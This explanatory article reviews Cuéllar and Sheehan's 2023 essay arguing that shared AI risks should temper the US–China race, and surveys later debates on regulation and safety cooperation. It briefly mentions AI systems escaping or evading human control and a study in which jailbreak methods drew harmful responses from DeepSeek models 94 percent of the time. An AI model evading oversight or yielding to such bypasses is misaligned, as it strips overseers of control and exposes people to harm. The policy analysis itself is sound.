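# Cuéllar and Sheehan's "AI Is Winning the AI Race": The Case for US–China Cooperation on Shared AI Risks

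## The essay, its authors and the debate it entered

"AI Is Winning the AI Race" is an essay about the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, wrote it for the Summer 2023 issue of Foreign Policy, an American magazine on international affairs. They argue that the technology is ahead of both countries, and they want the US government to try to avoid a catastrophe as well as keep its lead.

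The essay's subtitle, on the contents page of Foreign Policy's *The Scramble for AI* (2023), is "Success isn't just staying ahead of China," which implies that staying ahead is part of success. Cuéllar and Sheehan do want the United States to keep its lead. Foreign Policy's editors summarized the essay more starkly in their introduction to the issue, writing that whether the United States will stay ahead "might be the wrong question" and that policy experts should instead ask how to make catastrophic AI accidents less likely in interactions with China. Someone who read only that summary might take Cuéllar and Sheehan for opponents of competition.

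Cuéllar and Sheehan object to what can be called the race frame, the habit of treating AI chiefly as a contest that either the United States or China will win. They contrast it with shared risk, meaning a danger from AI that would harm both countries regardless of which one built the system. Two countries can compete hard over a technology and still both be harmed by the same accident.

### The issue and the authors

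Most of the issue took rivalry as its starting point. The editors reasoned that cutting-edge AI needs vast computing power, which requires the most advanced chips, and that a handful of companies and countries control those chips. They noted that Taiwan alone makes nearly 90 percent of the high-end ones. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, wrote the lead essay, *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (dated 19 June 2023). Retired general Stanley McChrystal and the AI specialist Anshu Roy wrote about predicting battlefield outcomes from data, and Alondra Nelson, a former technology policymaker in the Biden White House, wrote about regulation. In the show notes for a 14 July podcast promoting the issue, Foreign Policy described the most powerful countries as racing to dominate AI and asked, "Who will win?", roughly the question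 its editors had just said might be the wrong one.

Before becoming Carnegie's president in 2021, Cuéllar had been a justice of the Supreme Court of California, served in three presidential administrations, and led Stanford's institute for international studies. He was still Carnegie's president when the essay appeared. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) later named Avril Haines to succeed him from 28 September 2026. In mid-June 2023, Cuéllar predicted in *A Generative Moment* (2023) that cheap machine intelligence would bring "distress, and conflict" along with lively new chapters in human history.

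Sheehan brought the knowledge of China. According to his Carnegie Endowment profile, *Matt Sheehan*, he lived and worked there from 2010 to 2016, reads and speaks Mandarin, and studies the country's AI industry and technology policy. This matters for the essay because any plan for cooperation depends on whether Beijing has its own worries about AI. Three years after the essay, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan gave the name "AI safety in parallel" to a modest version of such cooperation, in which each country makes its own AI safer out of self-interest, with limited exchange and no binding agreement. The essay predates the phrase, which should not be read back into it.

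### A frame with a history, and so with critics

By 2023, talk of an AI arms race was at least six years old. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on the safety of very capable AI, links the growing rhetoric to two events in 2017. In July, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever became the leader in AI would lead the world.

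Objections came quickly. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of the field's ethical guidelines, argues that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality," makes developers less likely to take technical precautions and research groups less likely to talk to one another. If that is right, the way politicians and executives describe AI can make it less safe even without a real race. The passage offers an argument but no measurements, so the claim is best treated as a plausible worry.

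Foreign Policy itself had published a full-length objection to the frame in December 2019. Pascal and Hwang's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019) responded to Andrew Yang, who had declared in a Democratic presidential debate that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now." It also responded to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and which had delivered an interim report the month before. Pascal and Hwang conceded to both that China's strengths were real, that its use of AI for surveillance abused human rights, and that American leadership was "imperative."

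They rejected the idea that AI development has a finish line. Machine learning, they pointed out, is a bundle of methods that can recognise objects in photographs or compose symphonies, and it is far from clear what it would mean for a nation to win at it. They also did not regard AI as a strategic weapon, and expected it to improve drones and battlefield awareness only incrementally for the foreseeable future. They compared the anxiety about China with American fears of Japan in the 1980s and of the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s, and thought all of these fears were proxies for doubts about America's own strength.

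Pascal and Hwang concluded that superiority is necessary but not sufficient, and that a leading country also has to shape the rules and steady its relations with rivals. They therefore backed official talks with China and Russia on AI safety, military uses of AI and AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The commission's own report had recommended such talks, but they thought too few people had noticed. They also wanted Chinese and American researchers, engineers and companies to work together on applications. Track II dialogue is a third channel, in which experts talk without representing their governments. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review distinguishes this from "Track 1.5" talks, which officials attend in a private capacity.

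These recommendations overlap with Cuéllar and Sheehan's, but the reasons for them are nearly opposite. The 2019 argument against describing AI development as a race was that AI was too diffuse, and for the time being too modest, to be the prize in a contest between great powers. In the title of the 2023 essay, AI itself is winning the race, and the editors mentioned catastrophic accidents in their summary. A reader who accepted the 2019 argument because AI seemed overrated would have had to reconsider.

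Others had also turned the debate towards AI's dangers before Cuéllar and Sheehan. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* called on both countries to reduce "existential threats posed by AI accidents." It acknowledged that about nine in ten American adults saw China as a competitor or an enemy, and that calls for the two governments to work together on common problems were routinely ignored.

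### What changed at the end of 2022

In *Winning the Defining Contest* (2025), Williams dates a new era of US–China rivalry to late 2022. That October, the Biden administration issued sweeping export controls that restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. In November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people with no interest in computer science could see what a large language model did.

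The two events have a technical link. According to the scaling hypothesis, AI models improve as their data, computation and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) increase. If the hypothesis holds, a country without enough good chips will struggle to build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. CISAC's *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* uses "frontier AI" similarly, for the most powerful models of the day. ChatGPT made frontier models look valuable, and the controls targeted the chips that seemed to determine who could build them.

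Commentators began describing AI development as a race almost immediately. *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. 'arms race'* (Gordon, 2023) appeared in Fortune in January. In March, Sam Howell of CNAS told Foreign Policy (2023) that democratic values and open societies were "at stake" in the race, since the leading country would also set the rules for everybody else. CNAS's *America Can Win the AI Race* (2023), from April, uses history to argue that a country that falls behind in a general-purpose technology loses its place in the world. It compares shares of the world's manufacturing, which were roughly equal for Europe, China and India in 1790. By 1900, after Europe had industrialised, its share was 62 percent, while China's was six percent and India's was under two.

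That is the most serious version of the race frame, and it depends on the comparison with industrialisation, not on anyone's insecurity. The comparison supports the frame because industrialisation had large winners and losers, but weakens it because industrialisation had no finish line and many countries went through it. In March, when Iyengar asked experts the title question of *Who's Winning the AI Race?* (2023), Scharre also preferred the Industrial Revolution as a model, because several technologies had reinforced one another then. The article pairs his remark with the observation that AI "isn't a two-horse race."

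### The race as an argument against regulation

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, described how industry and national security figures had also used the idea of an AI race with China to oppose regulation in the United States. Its account covers three areas of policy.

The first is antitrust. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a press photographer captured, included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies." Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made a similar point in 2019. In 2021 an industry association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper warning that antitrust bills then before the House endangered national security. Former senior defence officials then made a similar case in a letter, and Politico later found that all twelve signatories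 had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the big technology companies.

On privacy, Zuckerberg warned that requiring consent for facial recognition could leave American firms behind their Chinese competitors. In 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the "global race with China" in arguing against a proposed federal privacy law. In industrial policy, the same argument was used to win public money. After the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence closed in 2021, its leaders, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, founded the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project with much the same goals. The group called technology platforms "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore."

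AI Now favours stronger regulation, and its documents on lobbying show little more than a motive. An argument can be sound even when the people who make it stand to profit. AI Now has better evidence against the premise that American companies need light rules because Chinese companies have none. By then, Beijing had moved against Alibaba and Tencent on antitrust grounds and had built up a growing body of data protection law. AI Now doesn't claim that those laws are adequate or well enforced, but they do show that China regulates its companies. Washington hadn't wholly accepted the industry's reasoning either. In July 2021, Biden issued an executive order that treated more competition at home as the answer to foreign monopolies.

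The pattern continued after 2023. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, as saying that AI's "single greatest risk" is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* notes that the Trump administration later titled its AI action plan "Winning the AI Race." Andreessen ranks losing the race above every other danger, which is nearly the opposite of Cuéllar and Sheehan's position that a country can be ahead and still suffer catastrophe.

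### Cooperation in order to win

Several other writers took up the same issues in the weeks around the essay's publication. At the end of May, an article in Foreign Affairs (2023) focused on the risk of an AI disaster in China, where haste had led to disasters before. In June, Robert Wright argued in the NonZero Newsletter that AI required a change in American foreign policy as large as the adoption of containment in the 1940s. In July, Musser's *China Isn't Losing Sleep Over ChatGPT* (2023) disputed that the two countries were racing in language models at all, while Axios' *How the U.S. could squander its global AI lead* (2023) reported fears that America would lose its advantage by adopting AI too slowly.

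Scharre is the most useful comparison, because he too wanted to keep some ties with China. *To Stay Ahead on AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China*, published in Time in April 2023, argued that complete separation would be bad strategy. His first reason was that shutting out Chinese students would send AI talent back to China. More than half of China's best undergraduates in AI went to the United States for graduate school, and over 90 percent of the Chinese undergraduates who moved there for a doctorate stayed afterwards.

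Scharre's second reason was chips. He criticised the October 2022 controls, even though he expected them to hold back China's most advanced models. China imports more than $400 billion of chips a year, so foreign suppliers have a strong incentive to remove American technology from their products, and Chinese data centres have an incentive to buy from domestic firms. The controls also tighten without any new decision in Washington, because the performance threshold is fixed and more chips cross it as they improve. He would have preferred to keep selling to Chinese commercial companies, so that they stayed dependent on American chips, while refusing sales for military use or human rights abuses. Washington had used that kind of dependence against the telecoms firm Huawei in 2020, when it cut off the company's access to advanced chips and crippled its 5G business abroad.

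In the lead essay of the Summer 2023 issue, Scharre wrote that current leading models "are not safe and no one knows how to reliably make them safe." He and Cuéllar and Sheehan largely agreed about the danger but differed over the purpose of contact with China. Scharre's rule in the Time article is to work with China "when the U.S. benefits more." Talent and chips pass that test. But an arrangement to warn each other about a dangerous failure might help both countries equally, or even help China more, and in that case the rule, read literally, would give Washington no reason to enter it. On Cuéllar and Sheehan's view Washington would have a reason, provided that an AI accident in one country would hurt the other.

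## Why the authors put shared danger ahead of the race

Cuéllar and Sheehan open with one of the questions officials in Washington ask them most often: who is winning the AI race between the United States and China? Their reply, which Transformer quoted in 2026, is that AI is winning and "we're nowhere near ready for what it will bring." Saying that AI is winning is a figure of speech, which roughly means that AI is becoming more capable faster than either government is learning to handle it.

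If the scaling hypothesis holds, companies can keep making models more powerful by spending more, even if they don't understand the models any better. Scientists disagree about where this leads, and governments have not prepared for it. Cuéllar and Sheehan therefore want Washington to ask how to prevent accidents.

### Which steps are evidence and which are judgment

The scaling step has the most evidence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe at least a decade in which more data and computing power steadily improved performance. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* contrasts scaling with a 1970s program for diagnosing bacterial infections. Researchers built it by writing down the rules doctors said they followed, so it lacked whatever the doctors couldn't put into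 words. AI researcher Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" is that general methods with a lot of computation usually beat attempts to recreate human thinking by hand. But the trend could still stop, and it doesn't show which abilities will appear next.

Scientists also disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance. In a survey covered in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up language models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Those answers predate the models of 2026. Some prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. By contrast, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts,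 whose combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of them thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years.

Cuéllar and Sheehan don't need to settle whether scaling will produce general intelligence. A system can cause a disaster without it, so their argument requires only a reasonable chance that scaling produces systems people can't reliably control. But if scaling leads to something enormously powerful, both accidents and being second could be worse. The scaling hypothesis therefore can't show by itself that preventing accidents should take priority over winning the race.

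The claim that governments are unprepared is a judgment, but a well-supported one. When the essay appeared, neither Britain nor the United States had a public institute for testing advanced AI. In December 2024, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues wrote in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that the new institutes were barely funded and that governments still lacked the teams and infrastructure to study the worst things an enemy might do with AI. Cuéllar helped write both works, so the second is not independent confirmation, but the dates and the lack of institutes are easy to check.

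Some evidence suggests that experts in both countries see the danger as shared. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by leading technical and policy figures in the United States and China. They found people on both sides who worried about AGI, AI rapidly improving itself, and systems escaping human control. A collection of statements can't show how common these worries are, or whether the people who hold them would choose safety over advantage.

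### A worked example

Whether shared risk should come before the race depends on how the danger compares with the benefit of winning. The example below and its numbers are invented for this reference.

Suppose two rival countries can each either be careful or race. Winning is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each country. The chance of catastrophe is 2 percent if both are careful, 5 percent if one races and 8 percent if both race. If there is no catastrophe, one country wins. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, it has a 60 percent chance and its rival has 40 percent.

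In this example, winning is worth 100 points, losing 0, and a catastrophe −1,000. If both countries are careful, each avoids catastrophe 98 percent of the time and wins half of those times, so its average result is 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 49 − 20 = 29. If one of them races instead, it avoids catastrophe 95 percent of the time and wins 60 percent of those times, so its average is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 57 − 50 = 7. Racing gains it 8 points from winning more often but loses it 30 from the added danger.

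If losing is instead worth −500, a world without catastrophe is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 500 = −200 on average at even odds, so two careful countries each get 0.98 × (−200) − 20 = −216. For a country racing alone, the same world is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 500 = −140, so it gets 0.95 × (−140) − 50 = −183. Racing alone now gives a country a better result than being careful, even though the danger is the same as before.

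| This country | Its rival | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of winning if there is none | Result if losing is worth 0 | Result if losing is worth −500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 2% | 50% | 29 | −216 |
| Races | Careful | 5% | 60% | 7 | −183 |
| Careful | Races | 5% | 40% | −12 | −297 |
| Races | Races | 8% | 50% | −34 | −264 |

When losing is worth 0, a country does best by being careful whatever its rival does (29 against 7, and −12 against −34). It needs no treaty, or even trust, because care is in its own interest. When losing is worth −500, it does best by racing whatever its rival does (−183 against −216, and −264 against −297). But if both race, each gets −264, when each could have had −216 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would gain from an agreement to be careful but each would also gain from breaking it.

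With these numbers, racing becomes the better choice once losing is worse than −200, a fifth as bad as a catastrophe. So two people could agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about racing, because one thinks a world led by the rival would be much worse than the other does. How bad the catastrophe would be matters just as much. If it is worth −10,000 instead of −1,000, being careful is best again, even when losing is worth −500.

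The example leaves out a lot. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the two governments may well assume different ones. It also treats the race as a single choice with one winner, when companies and governments make many choices over years and can respond to each other. A country therefore gets the −183, the most tempting number in the right-hand column, only for as long as its rival stays careful. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and they want Washington to avoid provoking it into starting.

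They also warn that racing could lead to war, which the table leaves out. Governments might hand more military decisions to machines, leaving less time to think in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so each side could misjudge the balance of power and expect to win. One side might strike first because it feared that the other's AI would soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers. James Fearon, a political scientist they cite, thinks countermeasures could keep even a superintelligence from finding them. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of a first strike can make a government quick to shoot. Adding war to the example would make racing look worse, though it is hard to say by how much.

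### How bad would losing be?

The bluntest objection to the essay is Marc Andreessen's claim, published at almost the same time, on 6 June 2023, that Chinese dominance is AI's greatest risk. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2023), Andreessen argued that China sees AI as a means of authoritarian control over its population and intends to spread that model around the world. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023) reported his closing call for companies, scientists and governments to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance," and the line "We win, they lose."

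The concern about authoritarian AI is serious because a country could avoid every accident and still find that its rival had spread surveillance and censorship tools across much of the world. In the example, this is a reason to give losing the race a value well below 0.

However, Andreessen reaches his ranking partly by ruling out catastrophe. He dismisses four of five common fears about AI, including the fear that it will kill people on a large scale. If the chance of catastrophe is zero, racing is the better choice in the example as long as winning is better than losing, even if losing is mild. He argues that AI is a machine with no goals and is no more likely than a car to decide to kill someone. But Cuéllar and Sheehan are asking about accidents, which can kill people even when the machine has no goals, as car accidents often do.

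The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, complained that it called people who worry about AI a cult without answering them. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he was objecting to the essay's reasoning, not its conclusion. Andreessen accepts only one fear, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. The US and China would share some of that risk. An engineered disease, for instance, could spread through both countries wherever the AI that helped design it came from.

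Cuéllar himself makes a better case for the importance of leading in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, which he wrote with the historian Philip Zelikow, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. They urge Washington to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI, and they say it is complacent to believe that America is far ahead. They cite Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on a broad range of tests. They worry most that "powerful enemies" might surprise the United States and its friends with a kind of AI that no Western company is building.

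In places this comes close to the race frame. Zelikow and colleagues want investment in the leading companies to keep up with whatever adversaries can spend. They also want governments to work with models trained specifically to be capable of terrible harm, to learn how to recognise and counter an enemy's models. Beijing might find it hard to tell this defensive work from preparation for an attack.

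Cuéllar and Sheehan say the US government must evaluate two threats: loss of control of a highly capable model, and its use by hostile people and states. They take no position on whether AGI is near or whether governments should push for it at all. They want a "base camp" right away, meaning enough expertise and computing power to assess the worst dangers and begin on countermeasures.

Cuéllar and Sheehan would keep the most sensitive defence work within a small circle of allies, but they also propose a wider group of countries that supply AI hardware. China would be welcome to join this group if it set up its own AI safety institute. They compare this arrangement to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members include countries that also share nuclear secrets within closer alliances. They praise the international scientific report on AI safety, whose panel already included China, and want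 China to stay involved.

The 2024 report is compatible with the essay's main claim, since it pursues both a lead over China and safety work with China, though separately. But the priorities have changed. Who is ahead is close to the centre of the report, and China's part in safety work comes late. The change may reflect Cuéllar's co-authors, the growing strength of Chinese models or a change of mind, and the two texts don't show which. Seeking a lead and cooperating on safety would conflict in particular decisions, such as whether to tell Beijing about a dangerous flaw when the warning would also reveal how an American model works.

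### Do safety rules cost a country its lead?

In the example, a country that chooses caution over racing lowers its chance of winning by ten percentage points. If caution lowers that chance by less, the case for racing weakens. With losing still valued at −500, racing is the better choice only if it adds more than about four points. The choice therefore depends a good deal on how much safety rules actually slow a country down.

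In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that one danger of regulation was that it might slow American industry enough for China to make faster progress. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, called such fears overblown. Chinese researchers had told them that China's large language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Of the Chinese models they examined, 17 had been trained on chips from the American company NVIDIA and only three on Chinese-made chips. The three writers compared these fears to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on Soviet strengths that turned out not to exist.

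Toner, Xiao and Ding, like AI Now, pointed out that Chinese companies already faced regulation, which they thought was far heavier than the American kind. A draft regulation from April 2023 would have required developers to verify that their models' training data and output were true. One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models weren't even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. But if heavy rules were holding Chinese companies back, they could hold American companies back too. Toner, Xiao and Ding answered that carefully designed regulation need not obstruct innovation, which shifts the debate from whether to regulate to how.

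In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety bills such as California's SB 53. These bills require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help with attacks that cause mass casualties. He guessed that the testing would cost a company about $25 million, or 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more he expected the next generation of models to cost. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would bring the total nearer to 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the next round of rules and concluded that a tenfold American advantage in computing power would shrink to about 9.8-fold.

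Alexander also equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If every tenfold increase in computing advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead, then a drop from 10-fold to 9.8-fold shortens it by three to six days. That seems too little to change the chance of winning by four percentage points. By comparison, he cites estimates that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in newly added computing power from between 10- and 30-fold to about twofold. He even thinks safety rules might help the United States, because they push companies to protect their models from theft and reduce the chance of an accident that leads to harsher laws.

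Rohit Krishnan accepts most of these premises in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* but thinks the calculation measures the wrong thing. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in its legal department, and he believes they slow the company by far more than that. Rules can also put off the young researchers whom labs most want to hire, and they tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008. Krishnan hasn't measured this slowdown, and he grants that Facebook presumably finds its lawyers worth having. Still, if he is right, the burden could be many times Alexander's figure. He also thinks the consequences of losing depend on what AI becomes. If it turns out to be an ordinary technology, a losing America would be in roughly Europe's position, which he thinks is "not that bad," but if it becomes something like a god, the loss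 would be permanent. These two outcomes are close to the two right-hand columns of the table.

China is the closest thing to a test of Krishnan's worry. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that China largely caught up with the United States during four years in which it had the most burdensome AI rules in the world. Its 2023 regulation requires developers to ask a model thousands of politically or socially sensitive questions before release, and the model has to answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly." The rules slowed companies at first. Some waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Then Chinese labs began to produce models that competed with American ones, and the gap of two or three years that Toner, Xiao and Ding had relied on mostly closed.

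Sheehan doesn't credit the rules with this, since he thinks capital, research talent and computing power matter far more than policy. He thinks capital and computing power have recently helped American companies regain some of their advantage. The sums involved make that plausible. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Sheehan also thinks it helped that Beijing wrote narrow rules quickly and revised them as it went, and that its regulators learned about the technology through years of meetings with companies.

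Between 2023 and 2025, China regulated AI more heavily than the United States did and still narrowed the gap, which is evidence against the claim that regulation hands the race to the other side. One country's experience can't show what would have happened without the rules, and China might have caught up sooner. Its rules were also mostly about censorship, so they are a poor guide to the cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities. But the proposals that Sheehan and Alexander discuss would demand much less of American companies than China demands of its own, and American companies have far more money and computing power to meet those demands.

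## How rivals could cooperate on AI safety

According to Foreign Policy's editors, Cuéllar and Sheehan want to make accidents less likely "in interactions with China." Such accidents could begin between the two countries, for instance if autonomous weapons on each side misread one another. They could also begin in a laboratory in either country, and Washington might make those rarer by talking to Beijing about how to test and control AI. The editors summarize the goal but give no method for reaching it.

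Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. That July, Sheehan, working without Cuéllar, set out a method called AI safety in parallel to explain what such a dialogue could achieve.

### Each country acts for itself

Sheehan expects the US and China to each act on AI safety because their own security requires it, whatever the other does. He thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, and that the most important decisions will be domestic. Contact between the two countries would help each improve at safety and see what the other is doing.

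*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses "coordination" for countries pursuing a common goal independently and "collaboration" for countries working on it together. Sheehan's plan is almost entirely coordination, with some exchange of information to make it work better. An arms control treaty works differently, because each country accepts a limit only if the other does too.

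In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt the idea of parallel action and give an example. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither adopted the policy in return for the other doing so, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This was an easy case, though, because neither government seems to have wanted to let a machine make that decision.

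Sheehan also rules out a bargain in which China does more on safety and the United States loosens its export controls. He argues that the safety problem keeps changing, so progress requires a lasting desire to solve it, and a government that acts only to win a concession will do the work half-heartedly. He thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to discuss chips. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly don't want Washington to use safety talks to press China into restricting its open models, which anyone can download and modify, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to slow its companies down. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review describes the same suspicion, that "AI safety" is another name for holding China back.

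Looser chip controls are probably what Beijing wants most, so keeping chips out of the talks gives China less reason to take part. It will take part seriously only if the exchange is useful in itself, which depends largely on what the two countries are willing to share.

### What to share with a rival

Sheehan would prioritize tests for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading a human operator's control. The two governments now plan to exchange testing methods and open a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But learning how to test for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable,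 he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it.

The percentages are illustrative, since nobody measures safety and capability on a common scale. The rule also covers only the model, but the danger depends on how people use it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously." If "25 percent safer" means each use of a model is 25 percent less likely to cause an accident, increasing use by more than a third would still raise the total number of accidents. One of RAND's concerns is that armed forces might adopt AI that is slightly safer but still unreliable.

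Safety research can also directly improve AI capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can teach it Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. A developer can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to a country short of chips. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of this eventually, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. It therefore prefers cooperation on less technical subjects, such as how to manage risks and report incidents.

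The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and control. It argues that both countries should publish their latest findings. Publishing could be worthwhile for the United States even if China published nothing, because it might make Chinese developers less likely to lose control of a model. They might also build the findings into open models used worldwide.

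The disagreement is partly about whether alignment research helps a company compete. The Center thinks it gives no long-term advantage. RAND's example of human feedback suggests otherwise, and Bucknall and colleagues also use human feedback to show how safety work can improve a model's performance. A government would have to judge each technique separately.

Bucknall and colleagues consider four areas of research in which rivals might cooperate. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as company safety frameworks or a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of what models can do. For each area, they judge how much cooperation would add to four risks.

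| Area of research | Advancing dangerous AI in general | Helping the rival gain ground | Exposing other sensitive information | Giving a partner the chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
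| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and they did not estimate the benefits of cooperating in each area. Protocols look safest because they mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations, which Sheehan puts near the top of his list, look riskier than protocols or verification. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to get the best possible performance out of it, and the techniques they use can also make it better at other work. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their models. Anyone who wants to build a dangerous ability can also use a scored test of it to measure their progress.

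Bucknall and colleagues leave room for rivals to cooperate on some evaluations. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) suggest that the two countries discuss how to look for dangers but keep what they find to themselves (Singer also contributed to the Bucknall paper). Experts could compare ways of organising a red team, a group that attacks a model's safety controls to expose weaknesses, without revealing the attacks that work best. They could also discuss laboratory studies that measure whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds. These talks could cover security rules and harmless substitutes for the real compounds, but not the methods for getting that help out of the model.

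Knight and Singer propose a similar limit for talks on safeguards. They would discuss content filters and restrictions on use, which sit outside the model, but exclude anything that requires access to its inner workings. To show why Chinese safeguards matter, they cite US government research in which standard methods of bypassing safety controls drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, versus 8 percent for comparable American systems.

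This division protects secrets, but it could also remove much of the benefit. Testers who can't get the best performance out of a model will underestimate how dangerous it is, and Knight and Singer would withhold the methods for getting that performance. Their plan would probably help a country set up a competent testing programme, but do less for a country that already has one.

Researchers already cooperate without their governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has stayed ahead since, though the data leave out 2023 and 2024. Most American safety research has no foreign co-author. The data cover only published papers, so we can't tell from them whether the two countries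 could exchange anything sensitive.

### The precedent of nuclear locks

Knight and Singer argue that even intense rivals can cooperate if they choose carefully what to disclose. They cite American scientists who, at the height of the Cold War, told the Soviet Union about technologies for preventing unauthorised nuclear use. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs in the early 1960s for permissive action links, devices that prevent a nuclear weapon from being detonated without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

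AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from the thing they make safe. Unlike a lock on a warhead, which doesn't make the warhead more powerful, training a model to follow instructions can make it more useful for almost anything. The engineers also knew what their lock had to do, but as Sheehan points out, even the world's leading AI scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful. The analogy fits open models especially badly, because a user who downloads one can change it without the developer's knowledge. MacCarthy and Schonander call security for such models an unsolved technical problem, and almost all of China's models are open.

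But American officials decided against sharing the nuclear locks with Pakistan, partly because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. This is the seatbelt problem again, and it means the precedent supports sharing with some rivals but not others. RAND thinks earlier contact between experts also made a difference. American specialists had been in contact with their Soviet counterparts, while a lack of contact hindered cooperation with Pakistan and China. If so, the United States and China have a reason to start talking about AI before they have anything important to share.

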